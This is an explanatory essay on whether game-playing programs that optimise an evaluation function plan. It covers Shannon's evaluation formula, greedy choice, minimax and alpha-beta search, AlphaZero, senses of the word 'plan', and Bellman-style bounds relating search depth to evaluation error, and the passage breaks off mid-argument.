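# Does a system that optimises an evaluation function have plans? Greedy choice, look-ahead search and planning

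## How a game-playing program chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. It gives positions numerical scores, compares the scores, and plays the move with the best one. People who watch engines play often say that an engine is preparing an attack or planning to trade into a won endgame. Others reply that the engine has no plan and only picks the highest score it can reach. Who is right depends partly on what counts as a plan, a word that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use in different senses. It also depends on what the program does between receiving the position and returning the move, which can be described exactly.

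*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) divides a typical engine into three components. One lists the legal moves, one searches through positions that could arise later in the game, and one evaluates positions.

### Shannon's formula

The basic design goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) first explained why a machine cannot, in practice, play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and reasoning backwards from the results. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

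Some games offer a short cut. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, anyone can write the size of each pile in binary, count the ones in each column, and know at once which side wins with correct play. Shannon doubted that chess would ever yield so simple and exact a rule. He proposed an approximate one instead, a static evaluation function, meaning a rule that gives a position a score from its present features alone, without playing out any moves. His example, put in a more compact notation, was:

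score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. A queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. The king is given 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else on the board. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weak, and each lowers its owner's score by half a point. M is the number of legal moves available, each worth a tenth of a point. A positive total favours White.

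Shannon offered the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates, and he expected counterexamples to almost any principle of chess. Computer scientists call a formula like his a heuristic, a rule or estimate that usually helps but is not guaranteed to be right.

### Greedy choice

The simplest way to use the formula is to look one move ahead. The program tries each legal move, scores the resulting position, and plays the move with the highest score. Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because it takes the option whose immediate result scores best, without examining what follows.

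Greedy methods sometimes find the best solution. The textbook example is making change with as few coins as possible, where the greedy method repeatedly takes the largest coin that does not exceed the amount remaining. Kozen and Zaks (1994) note in *Optimal bounds for the change-making problem* that this always gives the fewest coins with American coins of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 cents. It can fail with other sets of coins. If the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4, the greedy method makes 6 from a 4 and two 1s, although two 3s would use fewer coins.

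The greedy method works for American coins because the combinations it would miss are never optimal. Three dimes can always be replaced by a quarter and a nickel, and two nickels by a dime, as the University of Florida's *Data Structures, Algorithms, & Applications in C++* points out in its proof. The old British coinage lacked this property. In an example from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making*, two coins worth 48 halfpennies each make 96, but the greedy method pays out three coins, worth 60, 24 and 12.

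Kozen and Zaks also proved that if the greedy method fails to give the fewest coins for some amount, the smallest such amount lies strictly between the third-smallest coin plus one and the sum of the two largest coins. For coins of 1, 3 and 4, only 6 needs checking. The greedy rule is the same for every set of coins, but whether the best immediate step is part of the best overall solution depends on the coins.

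Chess is a bad currency for a greedy player.

### One small tree, worked through

Suppose it is White's turn, material is level, and White has two moves to consider. In move A, the queen captures a knight that a black pawn defends. Move B is a quiet move that captures nothing. On Shannon's values, ignoring mobility, the position after A scores +3 and the position after B scores 0, so a greedy program plays A.

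The next step is to add Black's replies. After A, Black can take the queen, and the score becomes 3 − 9 = −6. If Black overlooks the capture and makes a harmless move, the score stays at +3. After B, Black can keep the score at 0 or make a careless pawn move that leaves two weak pawns, at half a point each, which raises the score to +1.

| White's move | Score at once | Black's better reply | Black's worse reply | Backed-up value |
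|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes defended knight | +3 | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| B: quiet move | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

A high score is good for White and a low one good for Black. So the program assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, gives each of White's moves the score that this reply leads to, and plays the move with the highest result. A is now worth −6 and B is worth 0, so the program plays B. This procedure is minimax. In Shannon's notation, where M_i is a move by White and M_ij a reply to it, White chooses the move M_i that maximises

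min over j of f(M_ij M_i P).

In his example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores in the three groups of replies are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. To look further ahead, the program starts at the far end of the tree and works back to the current position, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

Minimax is a pessimistic rule because it assumes that the opponent uses the same evaluation function and never miscalculates. If Black tended to miss captures, A would be the better move, since it would win a knight, while B could gain a point at most.

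Four terms describe what happened in the tree. A ply is one move by one player. Marsland traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. The greedy program searched one ply and the minimax program two. (Shannon counted a move by each side as one, so his "two-move" strategy is four plies deep.) The horizon is the depth at which a search stops and relies on the static evaluation. The backed-up value is the score a position gets from later positions in the tree, here −6 for A and 0 for B. The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides that the search has found, here B followed by the reply that keeps the balance. Engines print this line, often many moves long, and it looks more like a plan than the rest of their output does.

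The greedy program went wrong because it evaluated the position after a capture but before the recapture. Shannon warned about this error. In an exchange of queens, White is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that evaluates the position at that moment gets a meaningless total. He proposed following captures, checks and similar forcing moves until the position settles, and only then applying the formula. Engine programmers adopted this idea and called it quiescence search. It does not fix every problem with searching to a fixed depth, such as the horizon effect, in which delaying moves push an unavoidable loss just beyond the depth searched.

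### Cutting the tree down

Deeper search takes much more computation. Marsland puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, so a full search ends in about 1.5 million positions at four plies and more than two trillion at eight. Shannon calculated that a machine examining three moves by each side, at a microsecond per position, would take over 16 minutes to choose a move and would still play weakly.

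Alpha-beta pruning removes much of the work without changing the result. If the program examines B first in the same small tree, it finds that B is worth 0. It then turns to A and looks at the capture of the queen, which scores −6. It can stop there, because Black can hold A to −6 or less, which makes A worse than B whatever the remaining reply scores. The program has scored three final positions instead of four.

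In a tree this small the saving is trivial, but it compounds. If a tree has W moves at every position and the search goes D plies deep, plain minimax scores W^D final positions. With the best move always first in line, alpha-beta needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 35 moves and eight plies that is about three million, roughly twice the cost of a full four-ply search. Good ordering can therefore almost double the depth a program reaches in a given time, which is why engine programmers put so much effort into guessing which move to examine first. The lecture notes for Stanford CS221, a university course on artificial intelligence, draw a useful contrast here: pruning is exact and works for any game, while an evaluation function is approximate and specific to one.

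Stockfish, the dominant engine of recent years, still divides the work this way, although it dropped handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1. A neural network now does the scoring. The network is a much larger formula than Shannon's, and a computer has adjusted its coefficients on an enormous number of example positions. It still assigns a value to a single position, and Stockfish uses that value in an alpha-beta search. The network is far better than Shannon's formula, but by the definition above it is also a static evaluation function.

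### Networks that guide a search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that uses one neural network with two outputs. The first output is a probability for each available move, which rates how promising the move looks before any search. A network that produces these probabilities is called a policy network. The second output is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result of the game from the current position. A network that produces this estimate is called a value network. AlphaZero began with random coefficients and played millions of games against itself. After each game, training moved the value estimates towards the actual result and the probabilities towards the moves that the search had come to favour.

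The program uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than alpha-beta, and builds its search tree unevenly, one position at a time. *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) describes the general scheme.

Starting from the current position, the program uses a selection rule to move down the existing tree until it reaches the edge, where it adds one new position. It then plays random moves from that position to the end of the game and uses the result to update the average score and visit count of every position on the path. It repeats these steps, starting from the current position each time.

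AlphaZero keeps this loop but replaces the random moves with the value network's estimate of the new position. Its selection rule favours moves with a high probability from the policy network, a high average value so far, and few visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the policy limits the breadth of the tree, because unpromising moves get few visits, and how the value estimate limits its depth, because no line has to run to the end of the game. When time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

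On the small tree, averaging gets closer to minimax as the number of visits grows. After a single visit to each reply, A averages −1.5 and B averages +0.5. The selection rule also chooses Black's moves, from Black's side, so further visits go mostly to the capture of the queen, and A's average falls towards −6. The method searches selectively. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and won their 100-game match without losing a game.

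### Measuring strength

Comparisons between such programs usually come in Elo points, a scale of playing strength on which only differences matter. The scale turns a rating gap D into an expected score for the stronger side, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation, gives the formula as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

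Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. The higher-rated player's expected score is about 0.76 with a gap of 200 points and about 0.91 with a gap of 400. (The official table in FIDE (2023) differs slightly and gives 0.92 for a gap of 400.) Draws contribute to the expected score, so 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance of winning.

Rating gaps among top engines are much smaller. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 rating points on its predecessor, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.56. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 in the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It scored 59 out of 100, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 65 on FIDE's table.

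### The same last step

A rating measures how well a program plays, but not how it chooses its moves. The one-ply and two-ply programs from the small tree are a better guide to that choice. Both use the same evaluation function and play the move with the highest score, but only the one-ply program gives up a queen for a knight.

A program that scores positions after one ply and a program that also examines the opponent's replies both choose the move with the highest number. So does AlphaZero, where the number is a count of visits. Is examining the replies enough to call a program a planner?

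## What the word "plan" can mean

Whether an engine has plans depends on what "plan" means, because an engine can satisfy one of the word's four senses and fail the rest. A plan can be a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Planning can also mean choosing by working out what would follow from each option. In a third sense, a plan is a lasting commitment that limits later choices. Finally, chess players use the word for a strategic idea with a reason behind it, such as attacking on the queenside because the centre is locked.

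### A sequence of actions that reaches a goal

The strictest definition comes from classical planning, a branch of AI that grew out of the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s. As Geffner, in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, sets it out, a planning problem has six parts:

- a finite set of states, S
- a known starting state, s₀
- a set of goal states, S_G, within S
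- for each state s, a set A(s) of actions that are possible there
- a function f(a, s) that gives the one state that follows when action a is taken in state s
- a positive cost c(a, s) for each action

A plan is then a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ such that each aᵢ is possible in sᵢ, each next state is sᵢ₊₁ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ), and the last state, sₙ₊₁, is a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. The function f is a transition model, the general term for anything that specifies which state follows from a given action, such as the rules of chess.

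Geffner's example has three places and three jobs, one at each place. The agent starts at place 3 and has to do jobs 1 and 2. One plan is to go to place 1, do job 1, go to place 2 and do job 2. No plan is shorter than these four actions, because the agent has to make two moves and do two jobs. Visiting the places in the opposite order also takes four actions. Six yes-or-no facts describe the situation (where the agent is and which jobs are done), which makes 64 combinations. The agent can reach only 24 of them because it can only be in one place at a time. Each further fact doubles the number of combinations, which is why real planners need heuristics.

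A goal is only the set S_G. It fixes where to end up and leaves open how to get there.

Unlike a plan, a policy assigns an action to every state, including states the agent never expected to be in. Suppose someone carries the agent back to place 3 just after it has done job 1. The next step in its plan, going from place 1 to place 2, is now impossible, but a policy would still supply an action. However, *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) treats policies and value functions as compact, indirect ways of representing plans. For example, if a function gives each state's distance from the goal, a program can reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring state with the lowest value, without storing a list of steps.

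Chess fits the classical definition badly because the opponent chooses half the moves, so White's action alone doesn't determine the position White faces next. Geffner also describes contingent planning, in which outcomes are uncertain, the agent can observe them as it goes, and solutions can be trees. A forced mate in two is a plan of this kind, with one first move and a mating answer to every reply.

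Most of the time, an engine has a principal variation but no forced mate. A principal variation is not a plan by the formal definition, because it includes moves that the engine does not control and stops at a position that merely scores well.

### Choosing by simulating the consequences

A plan can be a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as a recipe, whether its author reasoned it out or copied it. Cognitive scientists are usually more interested in the reasoning. In a 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues define planning as the process of making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

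Picking the highest number is the final step of planning as Kuperwajs and colleagues define it, so the common objection that an engine only picks the highest number doesn't show that it isn't planning. Whether it plans depends on how it got the number. A value backed up from twenty plies ahead involves a great deal of simulation, whereas a static evaluation of the current position involves none.

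(A pedant could object that minimax maximises the worst case and not the expected value. The two coincide if the program treats the opponent's best reply as certain, which is what minimax does.)

Simulation without a choice at the end is prediction. A weather model, for example, computes future states of the atmosphere but doesn't select among them. Some theorists have tried to bring planning and prediction together. Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, discusses a definition endorsed by the philosopher Andy Clark, in which people imagine a future goal as already real and then infer the intermediate states that would lead to it. Basso objects that the goal people first picture is accurate only in particular circumstances. Chess supports this objection, since hardly anyone at move ten can picture the final mating position and work backwards from it.

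Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act from rewards, define planning more broadly, as any computation that takes a model of the environment as input and produces or improves a policy. This definition omits the word "mentally", so it clearly covers machines. It also doesn't require the simulation to happen at the moment of choice. A program can spend weeks simulating games to adjust its policy, then play each move without simulating anything. Researchers use the term "decision-time planning" for predicting and comparing consequences at the moment of choice, to distinguish it from planning done beforehand. AlphaZero does both, since it searches during training to improve its network and searches again when it plays after training.

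The wider definition sets no minimum depth either. The greedy program that gave up its queen for a knight used the rules to generate the position after each legal move, then compared the scores. In reinforcement learning, this counts as the most rudimentary case of decision-time planning. Planning in this sense contrasts with model-free learning, in which a system comes to prefer actions that past rewards have reinforced, without working out what they lead to.

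### A commitment that outlasts the moment

The paper *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* summarises the view of the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose main work on plans appeared in 1987. For Bratman, plans are coherent structures of commitments directed at a goal. A person who has such a plan keeps to it unless something gives reason to reconsider, stops weighing options that conflict with it, and makes further decisions to fit it. Someone who imagines how a dozen careers would go but adopts none of them has no career plan in this sense.

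One of the paper's examples is a plan to open a record store. Before the decision, the store is one of several things the person could do. Afterwards, the person has to find premises and no longer seriously considers a job abroad that would begin in the same month. A goal need not have these effects. Many people have wanted to be fitter for years without ever planning to do anything about it. An intention can be as small as meaning to post a letter on the way home, and a plan in Bratman's sense coordinates many intentions so that they do not conflict. He argued that agents with little time to deliberate need such plans.

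A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a very persistent one can look like a commitment from outside. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on habits, describes how actions can fuse into a chunk that runs from start to finish without feedback from the result of each step. A chess player who plays ten opening moves from memory may be running such a chunk. Whether the player also has a commitment depends on what they do when the opponent leaves the known line. If they look for moves that serve the same aim, something besides the chunk was guiding their play.

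Commitment and simulation can each occur without the other. People adopt plans on impulse, with little or no simulation, and then stick to them for years. A basic engine simulates millions of positions, plays one move, and searches again on its next turn without having to follow the line it ranked best before.

### An idea with a reason

When chess players ask each other "what's your plan here?", they rarely want a list of moves. A good answer might be "attack on the queenside, because the centre is locked". Blocked pawns make it hard for the opponent to counterattack in the centre, so a slow attack on the wing has time to work. The answer includes an aim, a part of the board and a reason. Because the plan depends on a locked centre, the player knows to drop it when the centre opens.

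The Chessprogramming wiki's *Planning* quotes several masters. Eugene Znosko-Borovsky told players to look for a realisable plan in preference to the best move. Emanuel Lasker thought that finding the right plan was as hard as finding its sound justification. Alexander Kotov thought it better to follow an inferior plan consistently than to have none, and here the chess player's sense of the word overlaps with Bratman's. The wiki also gives the chess author Jan van Reek's division of play into tactics, positional play and strategy. Tactics aims to win material or give mate in the short term, positional play to improve the position over the medium term, and strategy to swing the balance over the long term. Players mostly use the word "plan" for positional play and strategy.

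Psychologists have a related notion that leaves out the reason. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan as a hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a series of operations. Their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, gives the example of deciding, while you brush your teeth, to answer a pile of letters after lunch. You do not list the correspondents or outline the replies. A classical plan has to specify every action, but this one starts as little more than the name of an activity, and you fill in the steps (read, draft, find a stamp) as you reach them.

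Miller, Galanter and Pribram wanted the concept to fill a gap in the psychology of their day. Edward Tolman had argued that rats form something like a map of a maze. His critic Edwin Guthrie replied that a map does not make a rat move, and that Tolman's theory left the animal "buried in thought". Miller and his co-authors took the objection seriously. They thought something had to connect knowing where the food is with going to get it.

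They found the connection in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. *Information Processing*, a review of the computer's influence on cognitive psychology, describes their plan as a program that guides behaviour. The program is built from loops in which the organism tests whether things are as they should be, acts if they are not, and repeats this until the test succeeds. Larger plans contain smaller ones, down to single movements. Agre (1988), in his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, objected that computational theories built on such structures had treated contingency and improvisation as marginal, although everyday activity is full of both.

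### Six cases

The table applies the four senses to six cases. The second column uses the classical definition, extended to trees of replies where there is an opponent. The third uses the definition of Kuperwajs and colleagues without the word "mentally", applied at the moment of choice.

| Case | Sequence of actions to a goal | Simulates and compares | Lasting commitment | Idea with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
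| One-ply engine | Only with mate in one | Barely, one move ahead | No | No |
| Twenty-ply engine | Only when it finds a forced mate | Yes | No, it chooses afresh each turn | Disputed |
| Route finder | Yes | Yes | In part, it keeps the route until the driver leaves it | No |
| Memorised opening book | In part, the lines stop well short of a win | No | No | Not in the moves themselves |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
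| Person following a recipe | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, having decided to cook the dish | Only if they know why the steps work |

The route finder is the textbook case of classical planning. Its states are junctions, its actions are stretches of road, and its costs are minutes or kilometres. It also shows how weak a commitment to a plan can be. The device keeps a route and bases its next instruction on it, but it drops the route after one missed turn and never has to fit the route with anything else it is doing.

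For a thermostat, the answer is no on all four counts, even though it reliably pursues a target temperature. It has something like a goal, and it has a disposition to switch the heating on when the room is cold. It is also a clear example of the loop that Miller, Galanter and Pribram used as a building block, but a single loop has no hierarchy and does not control the order of any steps.

An opening book is a stored collection of first moves, usually with answers to the opponent's main replies. That makes it a policy for a small part of the game. Its compilers may have analysed for months and had excellent reasons for every move, but a player who memorises only the moves doesn't learn the analysis or the reasons behind them.

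"Plan" can mean the activity of working out steps or the steps themselves, and much of the argument about engines switches between these meanings. The cook has a plan but may do no planning, because somebody else worked out the steps. The twenty-ply engine plans on every turn, but it seldom has a plan that lasts beyond that turn.

### What remains to argue about

In March 2020, members of TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, disputed whether engines plan. Thorsten Czub held that none do. He defined a plan as a concept of where to manoeuvre the pieces and why. Search might test such a concept, he wrote, but an engine's main line was not one. Shawul, in *When will the chess programmers write an engine that plans ?*, replied that he basically agreed and objected only to the definitions. He defined planning as the method by which a player carries out a strategy. In chess, he argued, that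 method is look-ahead search, so every engine plans unless it plays by static evaluation alone. He suggested that Czub wanted an engine that was better at strategy and relied less on search.

Another member imagined a human thinking about one move for ten years, with the plan growing deeper until it matched the line an engine found in a minute, and asked when it stopped being a plan. The example is effective against the idea that a line can be too deep to count as a plan, but less effective against Czub's main point, which was about reasons. Czub answered that a human plan does not even need legal moves, because a player can decide that a knight belongs on a certain square before seeing any way to get it there. That is not a plan by the classical definition, which requires every action to be possible in the state where it occurs.

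Agreeing on definitions would have ended most of this exchange, but it would not have settled Czub's claim that engines cannot abstract from a position or see structures in it, which is about what happens inside the programs. He exempted neural-network engines from part of his criticism, and Stockfish has since begun using a neural network for its evaluation too. Finding out what such networks represent takes experiments, however "plan" is defined.

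Each of the other senses leaves similar questions open. Under the classical definition, people can still disagree about what counts as a goal. Engines rarely have plans if only checkmate counts, but they often have them if any position worth +3 or more counts, because a backed-up value of +3 from a full minimax search means that White can reach such a position at the search horizon against every reply. That choice of goal is fairly arbitrary, but so are many of the goals human players set in the middle of a game.

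If planning means simulation, it is still unclear how much look-ahead is enough and whether a network that builds no search tree might be simulating moves internally. The second question needs its own criteria. The one-ply engine is a borderline case, but how it is classified matters little as long as everyone knows how far ahead it searches.

An investigator can test for commitment fairly directly by giving the engine the same position twice, once in the middle of its game and once with its memory wiped, while allowing for rules such as draw by repetition that depend on earlier moves. If the engine makes the same choice for the same reasons both times, no earlier decision was constraining it. A different choice would be a reason to look for a commitment but would not prove one, since leftover search results can also change a move.

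The chess player's sense of "plan" is the hardest to agree on because it involves a reason, and people disagree about where that reason has to be. In a typical case from the Chessprogramming wiki, a programmer adds bonuses for a rook on an open file and a rook on the seventh rank. The engine then tends to bring its rook to the open file and push on into the enemy position, much as a human with a plan would. The wiki calls this mimicking strategic planning, and says conventional alpha-beta programs have no real sense of planning beyond minimaxing scores within the horizon. The programmer knew why rooks belong on open files, but the engine has only the two bonuses. Anyone who says that it plans to invade on the seventh rank has to decide whether a reason in the programmer's head is enough.

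## Why greedy choice and look-ahead shade into each other

A bonus for a rook on an open file partly replaces a deeper search. Rooks on open files tend to win material or reach the seventh rank later, often beyond the engine's search depth, so the programmer adds the expected gain to the score. An engine that searched deep enough would find the gain without the bonus in positions where it was really there. In principle, programmers could build enough into the score for an engine searching a single ply to play every move of a deep search, though it would compute those moves differently.

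### Moving the search into the score

Write e(s) for the static score of a position s, and f(a, s) for the position that follows when a player makes move a in s. Write v(s, k) for the score of s after the program has searched k plies beyond it and backed up the results. With no plies to search, the program has only the static score:

v(s, 0) = e(s).

With k plies to search, it applies minimax to the next positions:

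v(s, k) = max over a of v(f(a, s), k − 1) on White's turn

v(s, k) = min over a of v(f(a, s), k − 1) on Black's turn

A search of d plies uses the first ply for White's own move and the other d − 1 for what follows. White therefore plays the move a with the highest value of

v(f(a, s), d − 1).

Suppose a one-ply program uses the evaluation function g, where g(s) = v(s, d − 1) for every position s. It plays the move a with the highest g(f(a, s)), which equals v(f(a, s), d − 1). The look-ahead program maximises the same expression, so the two programs play the same move if they break ties in the same way.

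In the small tree with the defended knight, the one-ply program gave up its queen because it scored move A at +3 and move B at 0. Suppose a programmer replaces those scores with the backed-up values, −6 and 0. The program still looks one ply ahead and takes the higher number, but now it plays B. It never generates the capture of the queen, because the programmer did that beforehand and included the result in the scores.

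Look-ahead can be divided between the search and the evaluation function at any depth. An eight-ply search makes the same choice as a three-ply search that uses values backed up from five further plies, or a seven-ply search that uses values backed up from one. Someone who sees only the moves cannot tell which of these programs is playing.

Whether g is a static evaluation function depends on how the program obtains its values. If the program looks up g(s) in a table, g is static, but if it calls a subroutine that plays out d − 1 plies, g is a search, even though both methods give the same values.

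Complete tables are practical only for small problems, so evaluation functions for larger ones have to approximate. Backgammon, for example, has about 10^20 positions, and a machine that handled a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them once.

### Greedy choice on exact values

The extreme case is an evaluation function that already takes the whole future into account. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman set out the equation that such a function has to satisfy. Suppose that action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a), and that each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any way of acting can collect, on average, from s onwards. Then

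V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that could follow. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In chess only one position can follow a given move, so the sum has a single term, and a minimum replaces the maximum on the opponent's turns.

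A program that has V* needs to look only one step ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves this in two parts. First, no policy can do better than V*. V*(s) is already the maximum over first actions, so any policy's first reward plus the discounted V* of the next state is at most V*(s). The same bound applies at every later state, and after n steps the remaining term has a weight of γ^n, which shrinks to zero. Second, the greedy policy always takes the maximising action, so each "at most" becomes "exactly" and the policy collects V*(s) in full.

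One of the survey's test problems is a corridor of 20 squares, numbered 0 to 19, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for stepping onto the last square. The exact value V* of square s is 0.99^(18 − s) for every square before the last. If the agent is on square 5 and can step either way, a step right scores 0.99^13, or about 0.878, and a step left scores 0.99^15, or about 0.860. The greedy program steps right, because under V* the distant reward makes neighbouring squares differ slightly in value. If its evaluation function gave zero everywhere, it would have to search 14 steps ahead to find any difference between the two directions.

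The program can skip even the single step of look-ahead if it stores a value, usually written Q*(s, a), for every action a in every state s. It then picks the action with the highest value in its current state, without needing a model of where any action leads.

The condition that γ is less than 1 matters in practice. Suppose a chess program scores every won position +1, with no discount and no limit on the length of the game. With king and queen against a bare king, most sensible moves keep the win, so they all score +1. A greedy player could move its queen back and forth for ever without giving mate. With a discount, quicker wins score higher, so the program chooses moves that lead to mate sooner.

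### How depth makes up for a poor evaluation

Suppose a program's evaluation is within ε of V* in every state. Backing the values up by one step reduces the largest error to at most γε, because taking a maximum over actions cannot increase the largest error and the discount multiplies it by γ. A search of d steps does this d − 1 times before it compares its options, and scoring those options applies the discount once more, so each score is wrong by at most γ^d ε.

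The program can choose badly if it overrates one option by that amount and underrates the best one by the same amount. A single choice can thus cost up to 2γ^d ε. The program may repeat the mistake at every step, but a mistake t steps from now counts for only γ^t as much, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The total loss is at most

2γ^d ε / (1 − γ).

Dimitri Bertsekas, who wrote standard textbooks on dynamic programming, gives this bound. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 10 in total.

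| Depth of search | Largest possible loss if ε = 1 | Largest possible loss if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The figure of 18 is useless because the loss can't exceed 10, but by 20 steps the bound is informative. We can also use the bound to compare the two ways of improving a program. Halving the error of the evaluation function lowers the bound as much as searching about 6.6 more steps when γ is 0.9, or 69 more when γ is 0.99.

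The formula rests on strong assumptions: the program has an exact model of what its actions lead to, examines every option to the full depth and searches again at every step. ε also has to cover the worst state anywhere, including states the program will never reach. Chess has no natural discount, and with γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it puts no limit on how badly a chess engine can play. For chess, the measured strength of engines with and without search is a better guide.

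If the program has to learn its transition model, more depth also means more chances for the model to be wrong. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound for this case, with a term for the evaluation's error that shrinks as the search gets longer and another for the model's error that doesn't. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, as before, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by up to one percentage point, the bound never falls below 1.8, however deep the program searches. A chess engine doesn't have this problem because its transition model is the rules of chess.

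### The argument from gradual steps

If depth and evaluation are interchangeable, it is hard to see how any particular amount of depth could turn a program into a planner. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. A program that searches one ply is greedy, so it does not plan.
2. Adding one ply never turns a program that does not plan into one that does.
3. Therefore no program plans, however deep it searches.

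This argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so there are no heaps. Most people reject that conclusion even though they can't say which grain makes the heap. The chess version is worth examining separately because its premises fail for more specific reasons.

People who build planners use "greedy" and "planning" in ways that can overlap, contrary to the assumption in the first premise. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) describes AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo as greedy with respect to multiple steps. Koenig (2002) titled a paper *Greedy On-Line Planning*. One of his examples is a robot that has a map and a compass but doesn't know where on the map it is. The robot finds the shortest sequence of moves that is certain to rule out at least one possible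 location, carries it out, and repeats the process. The method is greedy because the robot goes for the nearest gain in information regardless of later consequences, and it is planning because the robot works out a sequence of moves before making any of them.

This works well in ordinary mazes. In random mazes of 71 by 71 cells, Koenig's robot needed 9.1 moves on average to find out where it was, using about five plans of about two moves each. In two specially built mazes, one slightly smaller (4,563 cells) and one slightly larger (5,684 cells), it needed 82.5 and 98.0 moves. The robot has the usual strengths and weaknesses of a greedy method, although everybody in the field would call it a planner.

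Geffner gives an example that is harder to reconcile with the first premise. A red block stands on a blue one, with a green block beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with blue on green on red. From outside, his program is purely greedy, since it looks one move ahead and always takes the move that leads to the lowest estimated distance to the goal. It puts red on the table, green on red and blue on green. The estimate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 along the way, and the program never has to backtrack.

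However, the estimates come from plans. For each position, the program solves an easier version of the problem in which a block moved to a new place also stays in its old one. The number of moves in the solution is the position's score. These plans would not work if carried out, but their lengths help guide the program towards the goal. The program gets the score by working through the effects of actions, so the score is not a static evaluation in the sense used for chess. A program that looks only one ply ahead can have a planner inside its evaluation function, so its search depth does not settle whether it plans.

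Whether the second premise is true depends on what "plan" means. In the classical sense, a single ply can determine whether a system has a plan. A forced mate in two is a classical plan, and a three-ply search finds it while a two-ply search misses it. The boundary is sharp, but its depth varies from position to position.

If planning means simulating and comparing consequences, there is again a step that matters, but it comes before the argument starts. A program that picks the highest Q-value from a list uses no transition model, while a program that searches one ply uses the rules of the game as a model to work out where each move leads. Each later ply applies the same model further ahead. Someone who accepts this can agree that the tenth ply did not turn the program into a planner, because it was one from the first ply. They then have to call the greedy program that lost its queen a planner,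 if only a very bad one. This is less strange than it sounds, since people also make plans that go wrong on the next move.

Others will want to reserve the word "planning" for programs that look a good way ahead. Their boundary is vague, but it can still be real. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, yet a man of 150 cm is not tall and a man of 210 cm is. The argument also works equally well in reverse. A program that searches every line to the end of the game surely plans, and removing one ply never turns a planner into a non-planner, so a one-ply program plans. Both versions rely on the same kind of small step but reach opposite conclusions, so this kind of reasoning is unreliable.

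If a plan is a lasting commitment, both premises and the conclusion are true. Searching deeper never makes an engine commit to anything. But people who defend engines as planners don't usually claim that engines make lasting commitments, and counting plies is a roundabout way to refute that claim.

### The same move from different computations

A better argument for the second premise appeals directly to the equivalence. For every deep search, there is a one-ply program that plays the same moves. The one-ply program does not plan, so the deep search does not plan either. This argument involves no vague boundary and does not depend on small steps.

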